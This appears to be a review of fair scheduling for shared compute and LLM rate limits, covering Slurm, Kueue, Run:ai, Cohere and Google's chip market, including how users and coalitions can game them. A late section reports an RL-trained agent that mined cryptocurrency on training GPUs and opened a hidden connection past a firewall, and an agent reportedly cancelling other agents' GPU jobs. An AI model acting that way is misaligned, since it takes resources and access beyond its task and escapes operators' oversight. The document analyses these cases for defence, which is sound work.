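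*Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called Backpressure. Before each call, the gate checks token buckets for the provider's overall limit, each priority class and each client within a class. Classes may borrow unused capacity from one another. Within a class, the gate follows Dominant Resource Fairness, with requests and tokens as the two resources. If it rejects a call, it calculates when to try again and frees the worker slot in the meantime. The gate can only estimate a call's tokens in advance, so it corrects the buckets once the answer arrives.

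In the main test, six clients in three priority classes shared a limit of 60 requests per second. Each top-priority client ran four workflows at a time, each middle-priority client ran eight, and each low-priority client ran sixteen. With simple retries, clients received service roughly in proportion to the number of workflows they ran, so the lowest class received about four times as much as the highest.

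Kosorin and colleagues measured fairness with Jain's index. If client $i$ receives a fraction $r_i$ of the service to which it is entitled, the index for $n$ clients is

$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 when all clients receive the same fraction and $1/n$ when one client takes everything. The gate changed the results as follows:

| | Simple retries | Backpressure |
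|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 95th percentile delay, top class | 3,506 ms | 415 ms |
| Calls rejected by the provider | 23.2% | 4.1% |
| Successful calls per second | 55.5 | 49.6 |

Fairness reduced throughput by about 10 per cent in these tests, apparently because of the priority classes rather than the gate itself. When a single client overloaded the system, Backpressure had the highest throughput of the four methods tested, and when demand stayed below the limit it added no measurable delay. With priorities, the lower classes waited longer and the whole workload took up to 12 per cent longer to finish. The top class got about 41 per cent of successful calls, although it was entitled to half.

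Jain's index can also be high when a scheduler fails. With the priority classes switched off, the index reached 0.84 even though the top class no longer came first.

The gate helped more clearly when clients needed different resources. With simple retries, a client sending long prompts took 1.76 times its fair share, while two clients sending short prompts got about half of theirs. Backpressure reduced that client to 0.99 times its fair share and raised the other two to about 0.80 times theirs.

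All these tests used a simulated provider with fixed, known limits that no other traffic shared. Major providers also count rejected calls towards the limit, but the simulation did not, so simple retries would probably do worse in practice. If the gate loses contact with the shared record of its buckets, it lets every call through. This keeps work moving during a fault, but a client able to overload that record could disable fair scheduling for everyone.

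### A ceiling on the largest client

Instead of giving every client an equal claim, Park and Kim (2026), in *Computable Fairness*, limit how much the largest client can take. Each client has a score $z_i$ for its contribution, and the scheduler chooses client $i$ with probability

$$P_i=\frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, every client has the same chance, and if it is large, the client with the highest score almost always wins. The scheduler also caps each client's chance. It then lowers $\beta$ if the largest share over the last 400 steps is above a target, and raises it if that share is below the target.

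In a simulation with 1,000 clients and 4,200 steps, Park and Kim added a burst of demand, a period in which one client's score was inflated, and a temporary loss of a quarter of the capacity. These are the averages over ten runs, excluding the first 1,600 steps:

| Scheduler | Peak share of largest client | Jobs finished per step | Mean delay (steps) | 95th percentile delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
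| Adaptive $\beta$ with cap | 0.358 | 3.2304 | 66 | 383 |
| Highest score first | 0.473 | 3.2325 | 41 | 184 |
| Fixed $\beta$ | 0.471 | 3.2093 | 80 | 482 |
| Round robin | 0.534 | 2.9972 | 229 | 1,250 |

The adaptive scheduler cut the largest client's peak share by about a quarter compared with serving the highest score first, and it finished almost as many jobs. Mean delay was 1.6 times as high, and 95th-percentile delay was 2.1 times as high. The adaptive scheduler did better than a fixed $\beta$ on all four measures, so the apparent performance loss from fairness depends heavily on the baseline.

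The nearly equal throughput is weak evidence that the ceiling does not reduce throughput. Outside the burst, clients submitted an average of three jobs per step. Over time, a scheduler cannot finish more jobs than it receives, so any scheduler that kept up with demand would have had similar throughput. A pool that always has more work than it can handle would be a harder test.

The ceiling is also high, since a single client among 1,000 could still take more than a third of the service. Park and Kim did not compare their method with max-min fairness or Dominant Resource Fairness, and they acknowledge that the workload was stylised.

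### Where the costs arise

The largest losses of throughput came from **capacity that the rules kept idle**. Under Sheng and colleagues' strictest request limit, the server had to refuse work it had room for. Kosorin and colleagues found a similar loss with LiteLLM, a program that gave each client a fixed share of the provider's limit. It completed 35.4 calls per second, compared with 55.5 for simple retries, probably because no client could use another's spare share. VTC avoids this loss by changing only the order in which waiting requests run.

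**Lost cache reuse** is harder to avoid. Keeping an agent's context in memory during a tool call saves recomputation but can leave no room for other agents. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, keeping contexts in memory lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7.

Continuum, a scheduler that keeps contexts during tool use, reached up to 3.5 times the throughput of first-come-first-served. But as more agents shared the processor, its 99th-percentile slowdown rose from 3.5 to 25.5. Most agents benefited, but a few got very little service even though nobody was trying to exclude them.

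Duru's threshold for admitting delayed agents controls this trade-off. If the threshold is too low, agents push each other's contexts out of memory so often that both throughput and fairness decline. In simulations with up to 256 processors, fairness sometimes worsened as the pool grew, even with the same number of agents per processor. This happened because agents stayed on the processor that held their context while other processors were less busy.

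Preemption could reduce unfairness, because a scheduler that can interrupt requests need not wait for a full batch to finish. VTC never interrupts a request, partly because frequent interruptions are impractical on these servers. Duru pauses agents only between model calls, when no answer is in progress, so the main drawback is the memory their contexts lose. None of these tests measured the overhead of preemption separately.

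### No colluding clients

None of these tests included clients that deliberately colluded. Sheng and colleagues increased the load from one badly behaved client, Bali and colleagues let one client flood the server, and Park and Kim inflated one client's score. Kosorin and colleagues used several greedy clients, but each acted alone. The results show how well the schedulers contain heavy users acting alone, but a coalition could exploit weaknesses that these tests don't cover.

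A ceiling on individual clients is the easiest to get round. Three colluding clients could monopolise the service without any of them exceeding the 35.8 per cent share that Park and Kim measured, because three such shares add up to more than the whole pool. A client with no work of its own could cheat VTC by sending an ally's requests, as it could with a credit ledger. Backpressure has a further weakness because it takes the client's name and priority class from the calling code. If agents' owners control that code, they could claim a higher class or another client's share.

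Duru's measure might reward owners for dividing up their work. A minute of waiting raises normalised slowdown far more for a task that has completed ten seconds of work than for one that has completed ten minutes. An owner that repeatedly started short tasks might therefore keep getting ahead of long-running ones, unless the scheduler added up the work of all that owner's tasks. Lee and colleagues could not have detected this from their recorded sessions, because the agents in a recording do not change their behaviour when the scheduler changes.

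## Observation of running clusters and reported incidents

Users of a working cluster have deadlines, and they adapt to the scheduler's rules. Operators' documents describe those rules, and interviews and incident reports describe some of the ways users get around them. Nearly all of these users are people, and reports about AI agents are still rare.

### How Slurm forgets past use

Many research clusters run Slurm, a free scheduler developed mainly by the company SchedMD. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, Slurm ranks waiting jobs by a weighted sum of factors such as waiting time, job size and fair share. The fair-share factor is higher for accounts that have used less than their promised share. An account that has used more can still run jobs, but only when the machines would otherwise be idle.

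Old use counts for less than recent use. Schoenfelder (2021), in *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?*, quotes the formula from a presentation on Slurm:

$$U_H=U_0+D\,U_1+D^2U_2+\dots$$

Here $U_0$ is an account's use in the current period, $U_1$ its use in the period before, and so on. $D$ is a number between zero and one, set by the half-life, which is the time recorded use takes to lose half its weight. The default half-life is seven days, so $D$ is 1/2 if each period is a week.

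Suppose two teams have equal shares, and team 1 runs the whole cluster for four weeks while team 2 has no work. Team 1's recorded use is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 cluster-weeks. In week 5, team 2 arrives with enough jobs to fill the cluster. An older formula in Slurm's documentation converts recorded use into a fair-share factor, which for a top-level account is $F=2^{-U/S}$, where $U$ is the account's fraction of all recorded use and $S$ is its share:

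| | Recorded use, team 1 | Recorded use, team 2 | Factor, team 1 | Factor, team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 4 | 1.875 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| End of week 5, if only team 2 runs | 0.94 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Team 2 catches up just before the end of the week. Team 2 would need hardly any longer if team 1 had run alone for a year, because team 1's recorded use can never exceed two cluster-weeks. Against an equal rival, an idle team can therefore build up a claim to at most about one half-life of exclusive use. A coalition that sat out for months could build up a much larger claim under Karma, because Karma's credits don't fade.

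The operator chooses how quickly past use stops counting against a user. In SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025), an engineer advises a customer that a half-life of one day removes 96.9 per cent of an idle user's recorded use in five days ($1-(1/2)^5$). Harvill (2022) told other operators in *Question about fair share* that the University of Nebraska's computing centre used a half-life of 30 days. If fair share decided the order of jobs there, a team returning from a long absence could stay ahead of another team with an equal share for almost a month.

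The effect of fair share on a job's priority depends on the weight it is given. *Slurm job scheduler*, the documentation for the Niflheim research cluster, includes an example configuration that gives up to 1,000,000 points for fair share and up to 100,000 for waiting. Under these weights, team 2 would lead by 750,000 points at the start of week 5, so team 1's jobs could not overtake team 2's however long they waited.

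Slurm also blocks the kind of promotion that the rules of Huang and colleagues' GPU queue allow, because users can lower the priority of their own jobs but only privileged users can raise it. Adding users to an account doesn't enlarge the account's share, because the users' shares count only relative to one another. This arrangement works like Waldspurger and Weihl's currencies, and fails in the same way if an owner can open more accounts.

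If the operator gives job size any weight in setting priority, Slurm favours bigger jobs by default, and a job that asks for every node gets the highest size factor. Slurm also counts only processors towards an account's usage by default. A job that takes one processor and all the memory of a 16-processor machine therefore counts as one processor, even though it leaves nothing usable for anyone else. Operators can instead count whichever resource the job uses most, a rule close to dominant resource fairness (DRF).

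### Guaranteed quotas and spare capacity

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's cluster manager, Borg, which runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Borg checks each job against its owner's quota before queueing it. Google sells this quota to its teams by priority level and charges more for higher priority, so a team cannot simply declare all its work urgent.

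Kueue, which manages job queues on the cluster software Kubernetes, lets teams borrow each other's unused quota up to a limit. A team with a quota of 40 GPUs and a borrowing limit of 20 can hold at most 60, even if other GPUs are idle. The limit wastes some capacity but leaves GPUs for other teams to borrow.

Nvidia's Run:ai, another scheduler for Kubernetes, first gives each team its guaranteed quota and then divides the remaining GPUs by weight. Nvidia's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* explains how one team can take all the remaining GPUs without breaking any rule. In its example, a cluster has 100 GPUs, with 30 guaranteed to a language-model team and 20 to a vision team. The teams have equal claims on the other 50.

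The language-model team uses 10 GPUs to serve customers and wants to start a training job that needs 60. Its own quota covers 20 of these, so it needs 40 of the 50 shared GPUs. But its fair share of the shared GPUs is only 25, and the vision team always has smaller jobs ready. A scheduler that uses only the current state of the cluster keeps starting the vision team's jobs, so the large job waits indefinitely.

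This can happen even when two teams have identical claims. The older scheduling rule breaks ties in favour of the queue that was created first, and then by alphabetical order, so the same team wins every time.

Nvidia's remedy is to compare each team's recent use of the shared GPUs, over one week by default, with the share its weight entitled it to. If two teams have weights of 3 and 1 but used 90 and 10 per cent, the scheduler temporarily lowers the first team's weight and raises the second's. In Nvidia's simulation of the 100-GPU example, the large job started and the two teams then took turns. Guaranteed quotas did not change. Nvidia sells this software and chose the example, so the simulation shows how the rule works but is little evidence of how often such blockages occur.

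If the vision team held all 50 shared GPUs and its own 20, it would have only 70 per cent of the cluster. This would not count as monopolisation under Huang and colleagues' definition unless the operator applied the definition to the shared GPUs alone.

### Taking turns at Cohere

Cohere, which sells access to its language models, described a similar problem among its customers in *LLM Serving Fairness* (2026). In a single queue, a customer that sends 10,000 requests at once can make another customer's five requests wait behind them.

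Cohere first limits how many requests each customer may submit, and rejects a request early if the backlog would make it too late. Customers on higher-paid tiers go first. Within a tier, each customer has its own queue, and the scheduler visits the queues in turn, skipping empty ones. On each visit, a customer receives a small budget for its requests and, once that is used up, must wait for the next round. Customers can mark requests as urgent, but this only changes the order within their own queue.

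The unit used to measure a budget affects whether a customer can take more than its fair share. For models that sort or index text, Cohere counts tokens. For models that write answers, it counts each request as one, though a prompt of 100,000 tokens can take far more computation than one of 1,000. A customer could therefore increase its share of the hardware by packing more work into each request. Cohere acknowledges that counting requests works best when they are of similar size. The Virtual Token Counter avoids the problem by counting output tokens as the server generates them.

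Cohere's queues belong to organisations, so an organisation's thousand agents share the same turns, though an unnoticed second registration would bring a second set.

### How people get round the rules

In the paper that introduced DRF, Ghodsi and colleagues gave two examples of gaming by human users. One cluster had separate slots for two stages of data processing. A user noticed that the slots for one stage were crowded and restructured jobs to do that work in the other stage's slots. Another company gave users dedicated machines only if they kept them busy, so some users added loops to their programs that did nothing except raise utilisation.

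Many Borg users bought more quota than they needed, as insurance against future shortages. Google responded by selling more low-priority quota than its machines could supply. This made use of the spare capacity, but it meant that a low-priority job might pass the quota check and still not run.

British operators described comparable habits in *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the country should share its research computers. The researchers interviewed seven organisations between February and June 2026, including university and national computing services, the public research funder UKRI and a government department. They also surveyed ten people, mostly system administrators, research software engineers and funders.

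The most common habit was to overstate how long a job would run. A scheduler may stop a job that exceeds its stated time, so a generous estimate protects the user from losing the work, but it also makes the job harder to fit into gaps in the schedule. Zachariadis and colleagues therefore treat overestimates as partly strategic and partly a response to honest uncertainty. They recommend graduated penalties, a right of appeal and a grace period, because an automatic fine for every overestimate would punish newcomers who cannot yet predict their run times.

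Three of the services handle heavy or wasteful use in different ways:

- **DiRAC**, which serves physicists and astronomers, allocates credits for processor time after a scientific review. Unused credits expire every quarter, and a small project that uses less than 50 per cent of its allocation, or a large one that uses less than 80 per cent, faces a follow-up.
- **IRIS-SCRC** takes a project's earlier over-use or under-use into account when it decides on the next allocation.
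- **JASMIN**, a service for environmental data, has a principle of "no monopoly" and divides its processors lightly among groups of users. Its scarcest resource is storage, which a fair processor queue does nothing to protect.

DiRAC's rules discourage projects from hoarding credits, but they also give a project that is behind schedule a reason to run jobs it does not need. A similar incentive led to the loops in Ghodsi and colleagues' example. An operator can detect unneeded work only if it knows what the machines are computing, but most of the records in the study show only which machines a job had reserved. One director told the researchers that how much science a project produces has little to do with how much compute it was granted.

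Operators, funders and administrators supplied this evidence, and ordinary users had little chance to give their side. Zachariadis and colleagues relied mainly on claims that came up independently in organisations with different interests. This is good evidence that padding is common, but it gives no estimate of how many jobs are padded or by how much.

### Google's internal market for chips

Google lets its teams bid for the AI chips they use to train models. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which allocates several hundred thousand chips. Each team receives a steady income of credits, and an automatic bidder spends them according to the team's list of waiting jobs. People can set a maximum price for a job.

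About once a minute, the market computes a price at which the teams' requests fit the available chips. Suppose there are 100 chips and three teams that each want 80. They bid 60, 30 and 30 credits, so the price is 1.2 credits per chip and the teams get 50, 25 and 25 chips. If the first team asks for only 40, the price falls to 1 credit. That team gets its 40 chips and saves 20 credits for later, and the others get 30 chips each. Teams therefore have a reason not to request chips they don't need, which a fixed quota would not give them.

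Credits from different business units have different values. If Google gives unit $k$ a market weight of $W_k$ and the unit issues $C_k$ credits per hour, each credit is worth

$$\frac{W_k}{C_k}$$

in the common currency. As with lottery tickets, a unit that issues more credits gains no purchasing power over other units. Sivan and colleagues stress that a manager can raise one team's income without taking credits from anyone else. Its colleagues still pay for it, however. If a unit with a weight of 1,000 gives two teams 500 credits each and then raises one to 1,500, that team's purchasing power rises from 500 to 750 and the other's falls from 500 to 250.

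In two pools of comparable size with the same type of chip, jobs occupied 93 per cent of the chips under the market and 75 per cent under fixed allocations. Jobs that ran only because chips were idle accounted for 5.7 per cent under the market and 33.5 per cent under fixed allocations. When Google added new chips without announcing them, teams in the market soon found them through their low price.

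Differences between the teams in the two working pools may explain part of the gap, because this was not a controlled experiment. Occupancy also has the weakness that British operators described, since a chip counts as occupied whether or not its work is useful. The market interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed allocations do, because a team may lose chips when the price rises. To limit interruptions and prevent abuse, the market lets a team bid only what it could keep paying for 120 minutes.

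Sivan and colleagues identify two ways to cheat the market, though they don't report that anyone has used them. In one, a business unit with a weight of 1,000 could issue 10,000 credits an hour for ten hours and save them all. Each credit would be worth 0.1 in the common currency, so the savings would be worth 10,000. If the unit then issued only 1,000 credits an hour, each credit would be worth 1 and the savings 100,000. Google could prevent this by reducing the saved balances, but teams would then lose credits because of their managers' decision.

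The other method is more useful to a coalition. A team submits a job that will almost certainly never start, for instance because it needs every chip of one type at one site. The job's bid raises the price for everyone else, but the team pays only for jobs that run. Rivals use up their credits, and the coalition's other members can outbid them later. Charging for allocated chips instead of used ones would prevent this, but it might also charge honest teams for chips that a later stage of scheduling never delivered.

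Google can tolerate such gaps partly because its policies forbid employees from deliberately disrupting other teams. Operators of a pool shared by agents from competing companies would have to close these gaps. The fairness and efficiency proofs for the market also rely on the assumption that no team is big enough to move prices, but a coalition that bids together may well be big enough.

### Two incidents with AI agents

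Researchers at Alibaba reported the clearest known case of an agent diverting compute. They were training ROME, a language model that writes and runs code, by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and signs of cryptocurrency mining.

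The team first suspected a misconfigured server or an intruder. But the alerts kept recurring, and the researchers found that the alert times matched episodes in the training logs when the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer that could bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic. None of its tasks included instructions to do either.

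*Let It Flow* attributes this to the training, in which agents are free to try many actions, but includes no experiment that isolates the cause and no figure for the GPU time lost. The team responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data.

Neither a fair scheduler nor a quota would have stopped the mining, because the GPUs were already allocated to the training run. The scheduler cannot distinguish a GPU that is mining from one that is training, and the mining would even have counted towards a utilisation target. Restricting the agent's permissions would have worked better, because programs limited to approved addresses could not have connected to the outside computer or to a mining network. The firewall's log provided the proof, because it was outside the agent's workspace and the researchers could check it against their own records. Dai, Yang and colleagues used the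 same kind of comparison to catch falsified agent logs.

The evidence for a second incident is much weaker. In June 2026, one user posted that an agent running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had cancelled two other agents' GPU runs. If the post is accurate, the agent freed processors without requesting more than it needed, using extra identities or getting anyone's help. Anthropic's shared-machine study showed that agents with conflicting tasks may attack each other's work, but the experimenters had created the conflict.

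The obvious control here is job ownership, under which the scheduler accepts a cancellation only from the job's owner or an administrator. That may not be enough if one person starts several agents under the same account, because the agents' jobs then all belong to the same user. Each agent would need its own credentials, with permission to cancel only the jobs it had started. A quota would not have helped, because a cancellation uses no compute. A log with the agent's identity would at least have shown which agent sent the cancellation.

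### Hidden deals and untested policies

Neither incident involved an exchange of favours. As of October 2026, there is no known case of agents trading favours for compute outside an experiment, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. On a Slurm cluster, two agents could not promote each other, but they could run each other's jobs unnoticed. ROME's mining was discovered because it set off a firewall, whereas a favour between two agents in the same pool may not produce any unusual traffic.

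Outsiders can rarely look for exchanged favours. Zachariadis and colleagues asked British operators for job logs with the names removed, but none could release any on workable terms before the project ended, citing privacy, paperwork and the effort involved. The researchers had to use public records from the United States, which show that a few accounts submit a disproportionate number of jobs. Those accounts may have monopolised the machine, or they may simply have had more work.

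A running cluster also shows only what happens under the policy its operator chose. Zachariadis and colleagues considered it unethical to test rival policies on a live national system, so they replayed recorded jobs from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University, under different rules. Jobs used about a quarter of Anvil's capacity under every rule, and average waits ranged only from 2.3 to 5.3 minutes. In a crowded workload they built from the same records, the average wait was 113 minutes under first-come-first-served and 81 minutes under a rule based on job size. The difference in average slowdown between the worst-served and best-served accounts was 102 under first-come-first-served and 17 under the size-based rule.

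An operator could run a poor policy for years on a half-empty cluster without seeing any harm. Replaying recorded jobs also has a limit, because the users in the record submit the same jobs under every rule. Real users who learned that small jobs went first would probably split up their large ones.
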